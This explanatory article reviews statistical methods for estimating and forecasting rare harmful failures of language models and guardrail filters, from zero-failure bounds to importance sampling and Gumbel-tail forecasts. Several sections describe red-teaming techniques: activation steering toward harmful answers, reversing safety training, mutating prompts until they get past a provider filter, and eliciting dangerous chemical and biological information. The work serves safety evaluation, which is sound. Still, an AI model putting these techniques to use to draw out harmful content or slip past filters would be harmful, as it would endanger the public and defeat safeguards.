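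The formula works well when failures are much more common than false alarms, but it is unreliable when failures are rarer. If f is really 0.5% but the tester uses 0.45%, the formula gives 60 failures instead of ten. If the tester uses 0.55%, the result is negative. Measuring f precisely enough is impractical. With 10,000 human-labelled harmless responses, the 95% margin of error on f is about 0.14 percentage points, or 140 false alarms per 100,000 responses. Reducing that to ten would take about two million labelled responses. Even if f were known exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by chance by about 44 in either direction, which is enough to hide ten real failures.

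The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the test responses as on the labelled ones. If s is close to f, the judge flags harmful and harmless responses about equally often, so no correction can recover the true rate.

Having people reread everything the judge flagged is usually more practical. Checking 510 responses is feasible, and it removes the false reports without knowing f. It doesn't find failures the judge missed, which also weaken a clean result. If a judge catches only 80% of failures, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or from 0.57% to 0.72% for 520 prompts.

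A tester can also tell the judge to count borderline answers as failures. Kaur points out that this raises the measured rate, which may make it high enough to measure with a test of practical size. The resulting bound applies to the broader category, so it is also valid for the serious failures within it, but probably far too high for them.

### A proven lower bound for one prompt

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) try to turn such tests into formal guarantees about the chance that a model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt, which is the elicitation probability defined earlier. Their sampling method uses Clopper–Pearson and assumes that the responses are independent draws from the same model with the same prompt and settings. A tester can largely ensure this by controlling how the responses are generated. But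 if none of the sampled responses is harmful, the lower bound on this probability is zero, so the test can't show whether a harmful response is possible.

The paper's main contribution is a lower bound that needs no random sampling. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. The method searches for harmful responses and adds up their probabilities. It counts each response once and may miss some, so the total can't exceed the true chance of harm. The search uses the model's activations to decide which partial responses look most promising. If those guesses are poor, the bound will be less informative but still valid.

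For one prompt to a small Llama model, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, random sampling gave an interval from 0 to 4.9%. The search raised the lower end to about 6 in 10 million, but the remaining range still spans almost five orders of magnitude. For other prompts and settings, the lower bound was often below one in a billion. Such a bound proves that a harmful response is possible, but can't show that a model is safe.

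The method also needs access to the model's internal values and token probabilities, and it treats the judge as error-free. In several of the experiments, the judge was a list of forbidden words. In those cases, Nazeri and colleagues proved a lower bound on the chance that a listed word appears, and some of the answers with such words also included warnings or gave only general information.

### A certified limit on a filter's miss rate

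*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* gives an upper bound on a filter's miss rate over a population of attacks. One version of its method generates 20 prompts for an LLM judge, tests each on the same labelled attacks, and keeps those whose Clopper–Pearson bound is below a chosen limit.

Testing 20 candidates adds a risk that one may pass by luck. The method therefore divides the permitted chance of error, 10% in the experiments, equally among the candidates, which leaves 0.5% for each. The smallest set of injections had 149 attacks for certification. A single set of instructions chosen in advance could miss up to nine of these and still be certified as having a miss rate of at most 10%, whereas each of 20 candidates could miss only five.

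In four of twelve combinations of judge, dataset and limit, none of the 20 candidates qualified. A second version rewrites the instructions in response to earlier results, with restrictions on how much it can learn from the certification data. It found qualifying instructions in all twelve combinations. When the team repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of one dataset, the miss rate on new attacks stayed below the limit whenever the method issued a certificate.

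Those limits were high, at 10%, 20% or 30%. To certify a miss rate of 0.1% with 20 candidates, the first version would need about 5,300 labelled attacks and a candidate that missed none of them. Stricter limits can also block more harmless text. With one judge and a limit of 10%, the second version missed 2% of injections but let through only 58% of harmless documents. With a limit of 20%, it missed 11% and let through 86%.

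The certificate requires independent draws from one population. Random splits provide these, so the certificate's success on them confirms the mathematics but gives no evidence about attacks from other populations. The certificate also covers only one attempt with each attack. In a separate trial with 30 injections, the strictest instructions missed at most 7% even when an attacker could try 100 versions of each, but that test result carries no guarantee.

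## How are very small failure rates estimated?

A test with no failures can only put a ceiling on the failure rate. To measure the rate itself, a tester has to see the failure many times. If each of n independent samples fails with probability p, the standard error of the estimated rate, as a fraction of the rate, is

√[(1 − p) / (np)] ≈ 1/√(np)

The relative error of an estimated failure rate depends mainly on the number of failures observed, so a standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about a million samples, and the 95% margin of error is still about 20%. By comparison, 30,000 samples without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 10,000. At a rate of one in a billion, a standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion samples, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*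 (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026).

Several methods need far fewer samples. Most of them make failures common, count them, and then correct for the change.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws samples from a substitute distribution that produces many failures, then weights each sample to recover the true rate. Let p(x) be the true probability of a case x, which may be an input or a response, and q(x) its probability under the substitute. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if not. The true failure rate μ is the sum of p(x) over all failures. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

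μ = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the substitute distribution, so the tester can estimate it from n samples drawn from q:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

A failure that is 1,000 times as common under the substitute as in reality counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals μ on average over many repetitions, as long as the substitute can produce every failure that can really happen.

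Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, failures occur 20% of the time under the substitute, and every failure is 2,000 times more common than before. Each failure then has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. With 400 samples, the tester should see about 80 failures, which gives an estimate of 80 × 0.0005 / 400 = 0.0001. The only source of error is chance variation in the number of failures, so the relative error is √[0.8 / (0.2 × 400)], or 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about a million samples to achieve the same relative error.

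Real substitutes raise the probability of some failures more than others, which makes the weights unequal. Yang and colleagues separate the two sources of error:

(relative error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of samples that fail under the substitute, and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average weight. In the example, r is 0.2 and D is 0. If D were 3, reducing the error to 10% would take 1,900 samples instead of 400.

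### Auditing a live filter

A company can apply the same idea to its own traffic through stratified sampling. The filter has already scored every message, so the company can sort the messages that passed into groups by score, have people label a random sample from each group, and scale each group's results up to the group's full size.

In a hypothetical example, a filter passes ten million messages in a day. Of these, 10,000 scored just below the threshold and the other 9.99 million scored low. Reviewers label 1,000 messages from each group. They find 20 harmful messages in the near-threshold sample, which implies about 200 in that group, with a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 310. They find none in the low-scoring sample, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of that group, or about 30,000 messages, could still be harmful.

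Each labelled message in the near-threshold group represents 10 messages, while each in the low-scored group represents 9,990, so a single harmful message in the low-scored sample would have raised the total estimate from 200 to about 10,200. To bring that group's ceiling down to 200, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 low-scored messages and find none harmful.

This is a serious problem because many filters give the attacks they miss scores near zero, so most of the harmful messages could be in the group that the audit measures worst. A second signal, such as the output of a different filter, would let reviewers concentrate on low-scored messages that look suspicious for another reason.

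Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tested a signal of this kind for services whose privacy rules stop staff from reading messages. A separate model, which has learned only from labelled public data, receives each message with the guardrail's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is correct. They tested it on three open guardrails and 13 datasets, leaving out each dataset in turn. Assuming every verdict was correct would have been right 58% to 69% of the time, depending on the guardrail. The best version for each guardrail used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was right 79% to 84% of the time.

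Smaller models that estimated the probability that each verdict was correct were fairly good at ranking verdicts but poor at estimating error rates. When the best of these models ranked one guardrail's verdicts by reliability, the top fifth were correct about 37 percentage points more often than the bottom fifth. The best-calibrated model's probabilities still differed from the actual accuracy by about 21 points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for finding doubtful verdicts, not for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy. In a stricter version, where the separate model saw only a noisy code derived from each message, most of the benefit disappeared.

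Poor calibration would matter less if people could read even a small sample of the messages. Their labels would supply the rates, and the ranking would only determine which messages they read. If nobody may read the messages, the company cannot correct the probabilities. It is also unclear how well the ranking would work on real traffic. The guardrails in this test missed about half of the harmful inputs, whereas an audit may have to find a few hundred harmful messages among ten million.

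### Rare inputs

Before release, a company has no traffic to audit, so it has to choose a distribution of test inputs and estimate how often inputs drawn from it cause a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways of doing this on a task simple enough that the estimates can be checked.

Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial types of input, such as strings of random English words or pieces of Python code. Each token came from a fixed distribution, independently of the others. The rare event, standing in for a harmful answer, was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely next token. They selected tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, based on about 4.3 billion runs for each combination of model and input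 type. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 runs, usually too few for the event to occur even once in ordinary sampling.

Two of the methods search for inputs that cause the event and use importance sampling to correct for the bias this introduces. One uses the model's gradients, which indicate how each token affects the target token's score, to make tokens that raise that score more common at each position separately. The other starts from an input and repeatedly proposes changing one token. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that favours inputs with a high target score, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

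The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations without needing an input that causes the event. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the model's final activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target token. With 65,536 inputs, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. QLD assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. The second method is simpler and fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

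Both search methods were more accurate than QLD, and the bell curve method was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. Of the two searches, the position-by-position one did better on the smaller models, and the one that changes one token at a time did better on the larger models.

But a search can only estimate the probability of an event if it can find an example. Wu and Hilton describe a hypothetical model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a kind of scrambled code. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers. Their experiment also differs greatly from a test of a guardrail, since real prompts do not consist of independent tokens and a harmful answer is much longer than one token.

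### Does searching still win under a different score?

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the winner depends on how the comparison treats errors. For a true probability μ and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton had used the penalty

μ/e − ln(μ/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, and several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which a tester estimating a real failure rate would not have.

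Parulekar and Liu designed a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the evaluator choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They repeated the comparison on the same models and types of input. For the rarest events, the search methods frequently found nothing and estimated zero. QLD gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. When the two kinds of error counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's own method, which approaches the rare activations in stages, performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD performed better when underestimates counted much more.

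A company deciding whether to release a filter may prefer to overestimate its failure rate, since an underestimate could lead it to release an unsafe one. But QLD's errors vary with how rare the event is, so the company could not tell how much of a high estimate was real risk.

### Rare responses

A model can also give a harmful answer to the same prompt only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured this directly by giving five open models the 313 StrongREJECT prompts without any jailbreak. They generated one response to each prompt by choosing the most likely token at every step, then 10,000 more by sampling at a temperature of 1.

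| Model | Prompts with a harmful answer, one response | Prompts with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These figures measure the models' own failures to refuse. There was no separate filter, so the figures don't measure how often a filter would have missed the harmful answers.

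The figures for 10,000 responses also depend heavily on the automated judge, because its false alarms add up over repeated attempts. A rate of one false alarm per 10,000 harmless responses would by itself flag 63% of prompts. False alarms must have been rarer than that for Olmo and Phi-4, but not necessarily for the other models.

Generating 10,000 responses to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues estimated the same probabilities by importance sampling from an altered version of the model. They first compute the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples. They then add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes, a technique called activation steering, which makes harmful answers more common.

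The weight of a response is the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. Both probabilities are products over the tokens in the response, so small differences per token compound. If the original model gave each token a probability just 1% lower than the altered model did, a response of 500 tokens would have a weight of 0.99^500, or about 0.007. Responses with slightly different per-token ratios would therefore have very different weights, and a few responses could dominate the estimate.

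Angell and colleagues limit the weights by blending the altered model's token probabilities with the original's. They can also switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens, and every later token then has a ratio of exactly 1. They choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point from trial responses to a tenth of the prompts, then use the same settings for all the prompts.

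With 1,000 weighted samples per prompt, the estimates mostly matched the rates found in 10,000 ordinary responses. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The team also used it to estimate how often models flatter users or make things up in reply to harmless questions, and it saved more samples when the behaviour was rarer.

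The comparison can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, because at such rates 10,000 ordinary responses would usually contain no harmful answer. Some of the paper's estimates are much lower. For one prompt about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 paraphrases. The exact value for the original wording hardly matters if an ordinary user could ask the question the way that paraphrase does.

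In principle, the method could also test an output filter, because a tester can count a harmful answer that the filter lets through as a failure. The altered model would then have to produce the kinds of harmful text that the filter misses, because steering it towards harmful answers in general might mostly produce text that the filter blocks. The tester also needs access to the model's weights, which rules out most outside tests of commercial models.

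### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Splitting works without access to the model's internals. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, each of which includes the next. If F₁ is a mild version of a failure, F₂ a worse one, and so on up to the failure of interest, F, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | previous step)

Splitting can break an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 into four steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each, and a tester can measure each step with a modest number of samples. Parulekar and Liu's method applies splitting to activations. RareTrap, a method from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), applies it to prompts and needs only the model's responses.

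One RareTrap experiment estimated how often random prompts make Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high reasoning setting, generate at least 20,000 tokens. RareTrap started with 1,000 random prompts, and the 100 longest responses all had at least 878 tokens. It then made small random changes to the prompts that produced those responses, accepting a change only if the new response also had at least 878 tokens. This produced a new set of 1,000 prompts. The longest tenth of their responses had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth in the next set had at least 8,118.

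Each of these three steps has a probability of 1 in 10. In the final set, where every response had at least 8,118 tokens, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. It took 3,700 responses, since each new set reused 100 earlier ones. The same number of ordinary samples would have contained about one response of that length, too few for a useful estimate.

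Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against ordinary sampling in four settings. In each setting, the average of five RareTrap runs was within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. Eshra and colleagues did not test RareTrap's accuracy for much rarer events.

The estimated failure rate depends on how the random prompts are generated. RareTrap draws a list of 200 random numbers and converts it into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small language model, so the prompts do not resemble ordinary requests. Phi-4-reasoning's answers exceeded 20,000 tokens on all of its first 200 prompts. Using a different small model to create the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues present the rates as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour. They measured only overlong and repetitive answers, which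 waste computing power but are not harmful in the way a jailbreak is.

The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, but only about 30% of those in the fourth set. The procedure had no information about the filter, but it shifted towards prompts that got through because blocked prompts produce no long answer.

Splitting requires a measure that rises gradually toward a failure. Response length works well because it can increase in small steps. A filter's score could be the measure when testing a filter, but many filters score most messages close to 0 or 1, so there may be few intermediate scores between an attack that the filter blocks and one that it misses.

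### Other estimators from 2026

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that reverses the effect of safety training until the failures it suppressed become common. The method compares a model's token probabilities before and after the training, then pushes them in the opposite direction. In the main example, the model should write code that compares two secret values safely, and 124 of 1,024 responses failed at the chosen setting.

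ALE then uses the token probabilities of the failed responses to estimate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with the size of the push, and extends that slope in a straight line to the original model's setting. A similar method by Pernice and Aranguri grades responses at several settings and fits a line through the results, whereas ALE needs graded responses at only one. Of 41 ALE estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates measured by direct sampling, which were as low as a few in 100,000.

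Yang and colleagues instead train the substitute model, changing its weights to make the event more likely while penalizing large departures from the original. Most of their tests measure the chance that a particular token appears in the text, because they can calculate that probability accurately from the model's token probabilities even when it is one in a billion. For tokens with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for training. The estimates were still rough, though. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small, older model, 95% of estimates for these tokens were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

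In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted a method from physics to a tiny model that writes children's stories. They repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favoured stories that were harder to read. By combining runs that favoured such stories more or less strongly, they could estimate probabilities far below those they could measure with 4.2 million ordinary stories. Like splitting, the method needs a measure that changes gradually. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with known probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it never produced any of them.

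| Method | How it makes failures common | Access it needs | Behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Steers the model's activations | Model weights | Harmful answers, flattery, made-up facts |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Reverses the effect of safety training | Token probabilities before and after training | Insecure code |
| Yang and colleagues | Trains an altered model | Model weights | Chosen tokens, profanity |
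| Eshra and colleagues | Changes prompts in stages | Responses only | Overlong and repetitive answers |
| Dorman and colleagues | Rewrites the ends of responses | Mainly responses | Hard-to-read or improbable stories |

None of these experiments measured the miss rate of a separate guardrail.

### When the substitute misses a type of failure

The main weakness of importance sampling is that the altered model may rarely produce some of the failures that matter. For example, a model might have two types of failure, A and B, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the total rate is 1 in 10,000. The altered model produces type A in 20% of responses but type B in only 1 in 5,000. A tester who draws 400 samples from the altered model has a 92% chance of seeing no type B failures. In that case, the estimate will be about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate, with an apparent error of only 10%.

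If one type B failure appears, its weight is 0.25, compared with 0.00025 for type A. That single response raises the estimate to nearly seven times the true rate. The estimate is still unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the common underestimates, but a single run of the test will usually underestimate the rate.

Reichherzer and colleagues found clear examples of this in a set of coding tasks. In one case, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of about 1.2 in 10,000. Importance sampling from the amplified model gave an estimate of only 1.3% of that rate, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2.0% of it. Even the top of this narrow interval was about 50 times lower than the direct result. None of the failing programs from direct sampling appeared among the amplified model's failures. In another case with no overlap, the importance-sampling estimate was 11 times too high.

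ALE's straight-line method did better in both of those cases, with estimates 1.31 and 0.86 times the direct rate, but elsewhere one of its estimates was about eight times too low and another was five times too high. Importance sampling from the same responses gave estimates within about 40% of the direct rate in all seven cases where at least 90% of the real failures had a matching program in the amplified sample. Testers can't check this overlap in advance, because doing so requires the large direct sample they are trying to avoid.

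### Checking an estimate

One common check is the effective sample size, which shows whether a few samples dominate the estimate:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 80 failures with equal weights, the effective sample size is 80. If one failure has 79 times the weight of each of the others, it falls to about 4, a clear warning that the estimate depends heavily on that one failure. A high value is only weak evidence that the estimate is reliable, because it doesn't account for failures the tester never saw. In the example with two types of failure, a tester who saw only type A would get a perfect value. Yang and colleagues use this measure to guide training, but warn that it can't show whether the substitute covers failures that have not appeared.

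Testers can also compare two estimators with different assumptions. ALE reports an importance-sampling estimate alongside its main one, and if the two differ widely, at least one is wrong. Repeating the test with a different substitute may reveal failures that the first one missed, though two substitutes built from the same examples could miss the same failures.

For methods that make repeated small changes, testers can check whether the results have settled. Dorman and colleagues discarded the first tenth of each run and excluded settings where separate runs disagreed too much. They also compared the results with those from runs half as long. Some estimates for the rarest stories changed by almost their full value, so the team treated them only as rough order-of-magnitude estimates.

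A stronger check tests a method on events whose probability is already known. Angell and colleagues used failures common enough to measure directly, and Yang and colleagues used tokens whose probability they could calculate. Good results on these events show that a method can work, but harmful answers may take more varied forms than a chosen token.

An importance-sampling estimate is much better evidence that a failure rate is high than that it is low. Because the estimate can't be negative and its average is never above the true rate, it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 times the true rate or more. If the judge is accurate, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is more than a twentieth of the estimate, even if the substitute misses some types of failure. The estimate gives no similar upper bound without an assumption about what the substitute covers. To put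 an upper bound on the rate of failures that the substitute might never produce, the tester has to use ordinary samples and the rule of three.

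## Can a small test forecast the worst failures in use?

Importance sampling and splitting measure failures in a population that the tester has chosen. A company also needs to know what will happen when a system it tested on 1,000 queries receives millions. The worst of those millions will probably be far more dangerous than the worst of the 1,000. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast this difference from the test queries alone, and it can work even if every response in the test was safe.

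The forecast uses elicitation probabilities instead of a count of failures. Two sets of 1,000 queries can each produce 1,000 safe responses even if the highest elicitation probability is one in a million in one set and one in 50 in the other. The pattern of the highest probabilities suggests what a larger sample would contain. This method forecasts the effect of new queries, unlike SABER, which forecasts the effect of more attempts at the same requests.

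### Three measures of risk in use

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. If it is 0.3, someone who finds that query and sends it repeatedly will succeed in about three of every ten attempts.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold τ. With τ = 0.5, it is the share of queries that produce the unwanted behaviour more than half the time.

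The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The risk from the worst single query can be far lower than the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one query produces a failure. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the worst-query risk is one in a million, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

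All three depend on the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method forecasts those first. Let Qₚ(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of Qₚ(1,000), and the method must extrapolate from it to Qₚ(100,000).

### Extending the tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, compare its main theorem to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many measurements tend towards a bell curve almost regardless of the quantity measured. Similarly, if the rescaled maximum of a sample settles into a fixed distribution as the sample grows, that distribution belongs to one of three types. The first arises from quantities with very heavy tails, and the second from many quantities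 with a fixed upper limit. The third, the Gumbel type, arises from many common distributions, including the normal and the exponential.

A tester can therefore draw conclusions about values beyond the largest one observed without knowing the whole distribution. But the tester has to assume which type applies and that the sample reaches far enough into the tail for the theorem to hold approximately.

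Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type and call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method. It starts by converting each query's elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but spreads out small values of p. It is −2.63 when p is one in a million, −1.93 when p is one in a thousand, and 0.37 when p is one half.

The survival probability S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ. For a Gumbel tail, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line at high scores:

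log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope a is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores. By definition, a share 1/n of queries lies above the score Q(n), so

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

The left side equals −log n. Rearranging gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The original paper has log n − b in this last line, which doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the correct version. To turn the score back into a probability, the tester computes exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

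### A worked example

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 queries, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The tenth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the highest is 1 in 1,000, which correspond to scores of −2.220 and −1.933. The log survival probabilities are log(10/1,000) = −4.605 and log(1/1,000) = −6.908. The line through these points has a = −8.00 and b = −22.38. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so

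Q(100,000) = −(11.51 − 22.38) / (−8.00) = −1.36

which corresponds to an elicitation probability of about 2%. The table extends the same line further.

| Number of queries | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1 million | 5% |
| 1 billion | 29% |

With the sign of b reversed, the formula would give 97% for the original 1,000 queries, where the tester observed 0.1%.

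The line also gives the other two measures. It reaches an elicitation probability of 1% at n = 26,000, so the behaviour frequency for τ = 1% is about 1 in 26,000. The tester estimates the aggregate risk by simulating queries, taking the common ones from the test results and the rare ones from the line. If the lower 99% of queries never produce the behaviour, the aggregate risk over 100,000 queries is about 42%, even though the worst single query produces it only 2% of the time.

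### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the information. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all from 2024. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

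They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores, not only the highest ten. The errors in the table are average absolute differences between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value, so an error of 1 corresponds to a forecast that is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | How the team measured elicitation probability | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
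|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | Probability of one fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | Probability of a keyword in that sentence | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | Probability of one fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | Probability of one multiple-choice answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | Probability of one multiple-choice answer | 1.0 | 4.1 |

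An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts in the same experiment were within a factor of ten of the truth. For the average to reach 1.7, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues also report a higher figure, 86% within a factor of ten, for forecasts about misuse from 900 queries to 90,000. That figure is for one relatively large evaluation set, while the 72% covers all the sizes, and larger sets gave better forecasts. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The baseline hardly improved, because more queries from the middle of the distribution add little information about its tail.

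A forecast that is too low could lead a company to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk for dangerous substances in 34% of cases, and the log-normal method did so in 72%.

The first and third rows of the table are less informative than they look, because the model could have given the same dangerous information in many other words. The probability of one exact sentence was sometimes as low as 10⁻⁴⁰. The difference between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻²⁸ does not matter to a company, but it counts as an error of 2 in the average.

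A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The team sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They extrapolated from at most 1,000 queries to at most 10,000, with an average error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst test query would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47. When the highest elicitation probability was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in the larger set, the method predicted that it would exceed 0.5 75% of the time. This is the best evidence that the method is useful, although the presence of a keyword doesn't prove that an answer would work.

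Sampling hundreds of responses per query takes a lot of compute, and if none of 100 samples for a query is harmful, the estimate of p is zero and the score is undefined. Better estimates of p would help. Angell and colleagues used importance-sampling estimates of p in a similar forecast, which matched the worst-query risk well, but they extrapolated only from about 2,300 paraphrased queries to 5,400.

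The forecasts can also guide a search for failures. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack queries on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast gave the better model 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the model that did better more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

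### Ten points and a long line

The fit depends on only the top ten queries in the test set, and a different random test set would have a different top ten. For behaviour frequency in the substance tests, averaging the forecasts from many random test sets cut the error from 0.8 to 0.4, so about half of the error probably came from which queries happened to be chosen. A company with only one test set can't reduce the error this way.

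This uncertainty grows the further the forecast extrapolates. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a slope fitted this way to k points has a standard error of roughly √(2/k) of its value, or 45% for ten points. In the worked example, if the value for 1,000 queries is right but the slope is one standard error too steep or too shallow, the forecast ranges from 1% to 9% for 100,000 queries and from 12% to 74% for a billion.

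Using more points would reduce this error but could introduce another, because the lower scores may not lie on the same line. The ten highest of 1,000 queries are the top 1%, and the straight part of the tail may not start there. For example, the maximum of a normal distribution tends towards a Gumbel distribution, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the normal distribution's log survival curve keeps bending downwards, so a straight line through any part of it eventually gives forecasts that are too high.

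None of the experiments extrapolated by more than about a factor of 1,000. On a logarithmic plot, going from 1,000 queries to a billion is twice as far as going from 1,000 to a million, although Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out.

### When do forecasts come out too low?

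Even a perfect forecast of Q(n) would underestimate the worst of n user queries about 63% of the time, because each query has a 1/n chance of exceeding Q(n). The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the maximum only 34% of the time, which suggests that its forecasts tend to be higher than Q(n).

Schwarzer and Niekum traced this bias by splitting the forecast error into parts. One part remains even if the tail is exactly straight, and it depends only on the number of points in the fit and the length of the extrapolation. With ten points and a deployment ten times the size of the test, the forecast score is too high by about a third of the increase it is meant to predict. This is probably because the formula divides by the slope, so a slope that is too shallow raises the forecast more than a slope that is too steep by the same amount lowers it. In the range of 1% to 9% above, the upper end is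 much further from the central forecast of 2% than the lower end is.

A second part of the forecast's error comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if very high scores are rarer than the straight line implies, and too low if they are more common.

The third part is the most dangerous for safety. Suppose a rare type of query, making up a share ε of the population, has much higher elicitation probabilities than the rest. The chance that it is absent from a test of m queries but present among N queries in use is

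(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the test has 1,000 queries and the deployed system receives 100,000, there is a 90% chance that the rare type appears in deployment but not in the test. All ten points in the fit then come from ordinary queries, so the line reflects only their pattern. The forecast can be too low by any amount, depending on how bad the rare type is. Neither fitting a more flexible curve nor adjusting the forecast by its average past error helps, because the test contains no information about the rare type.

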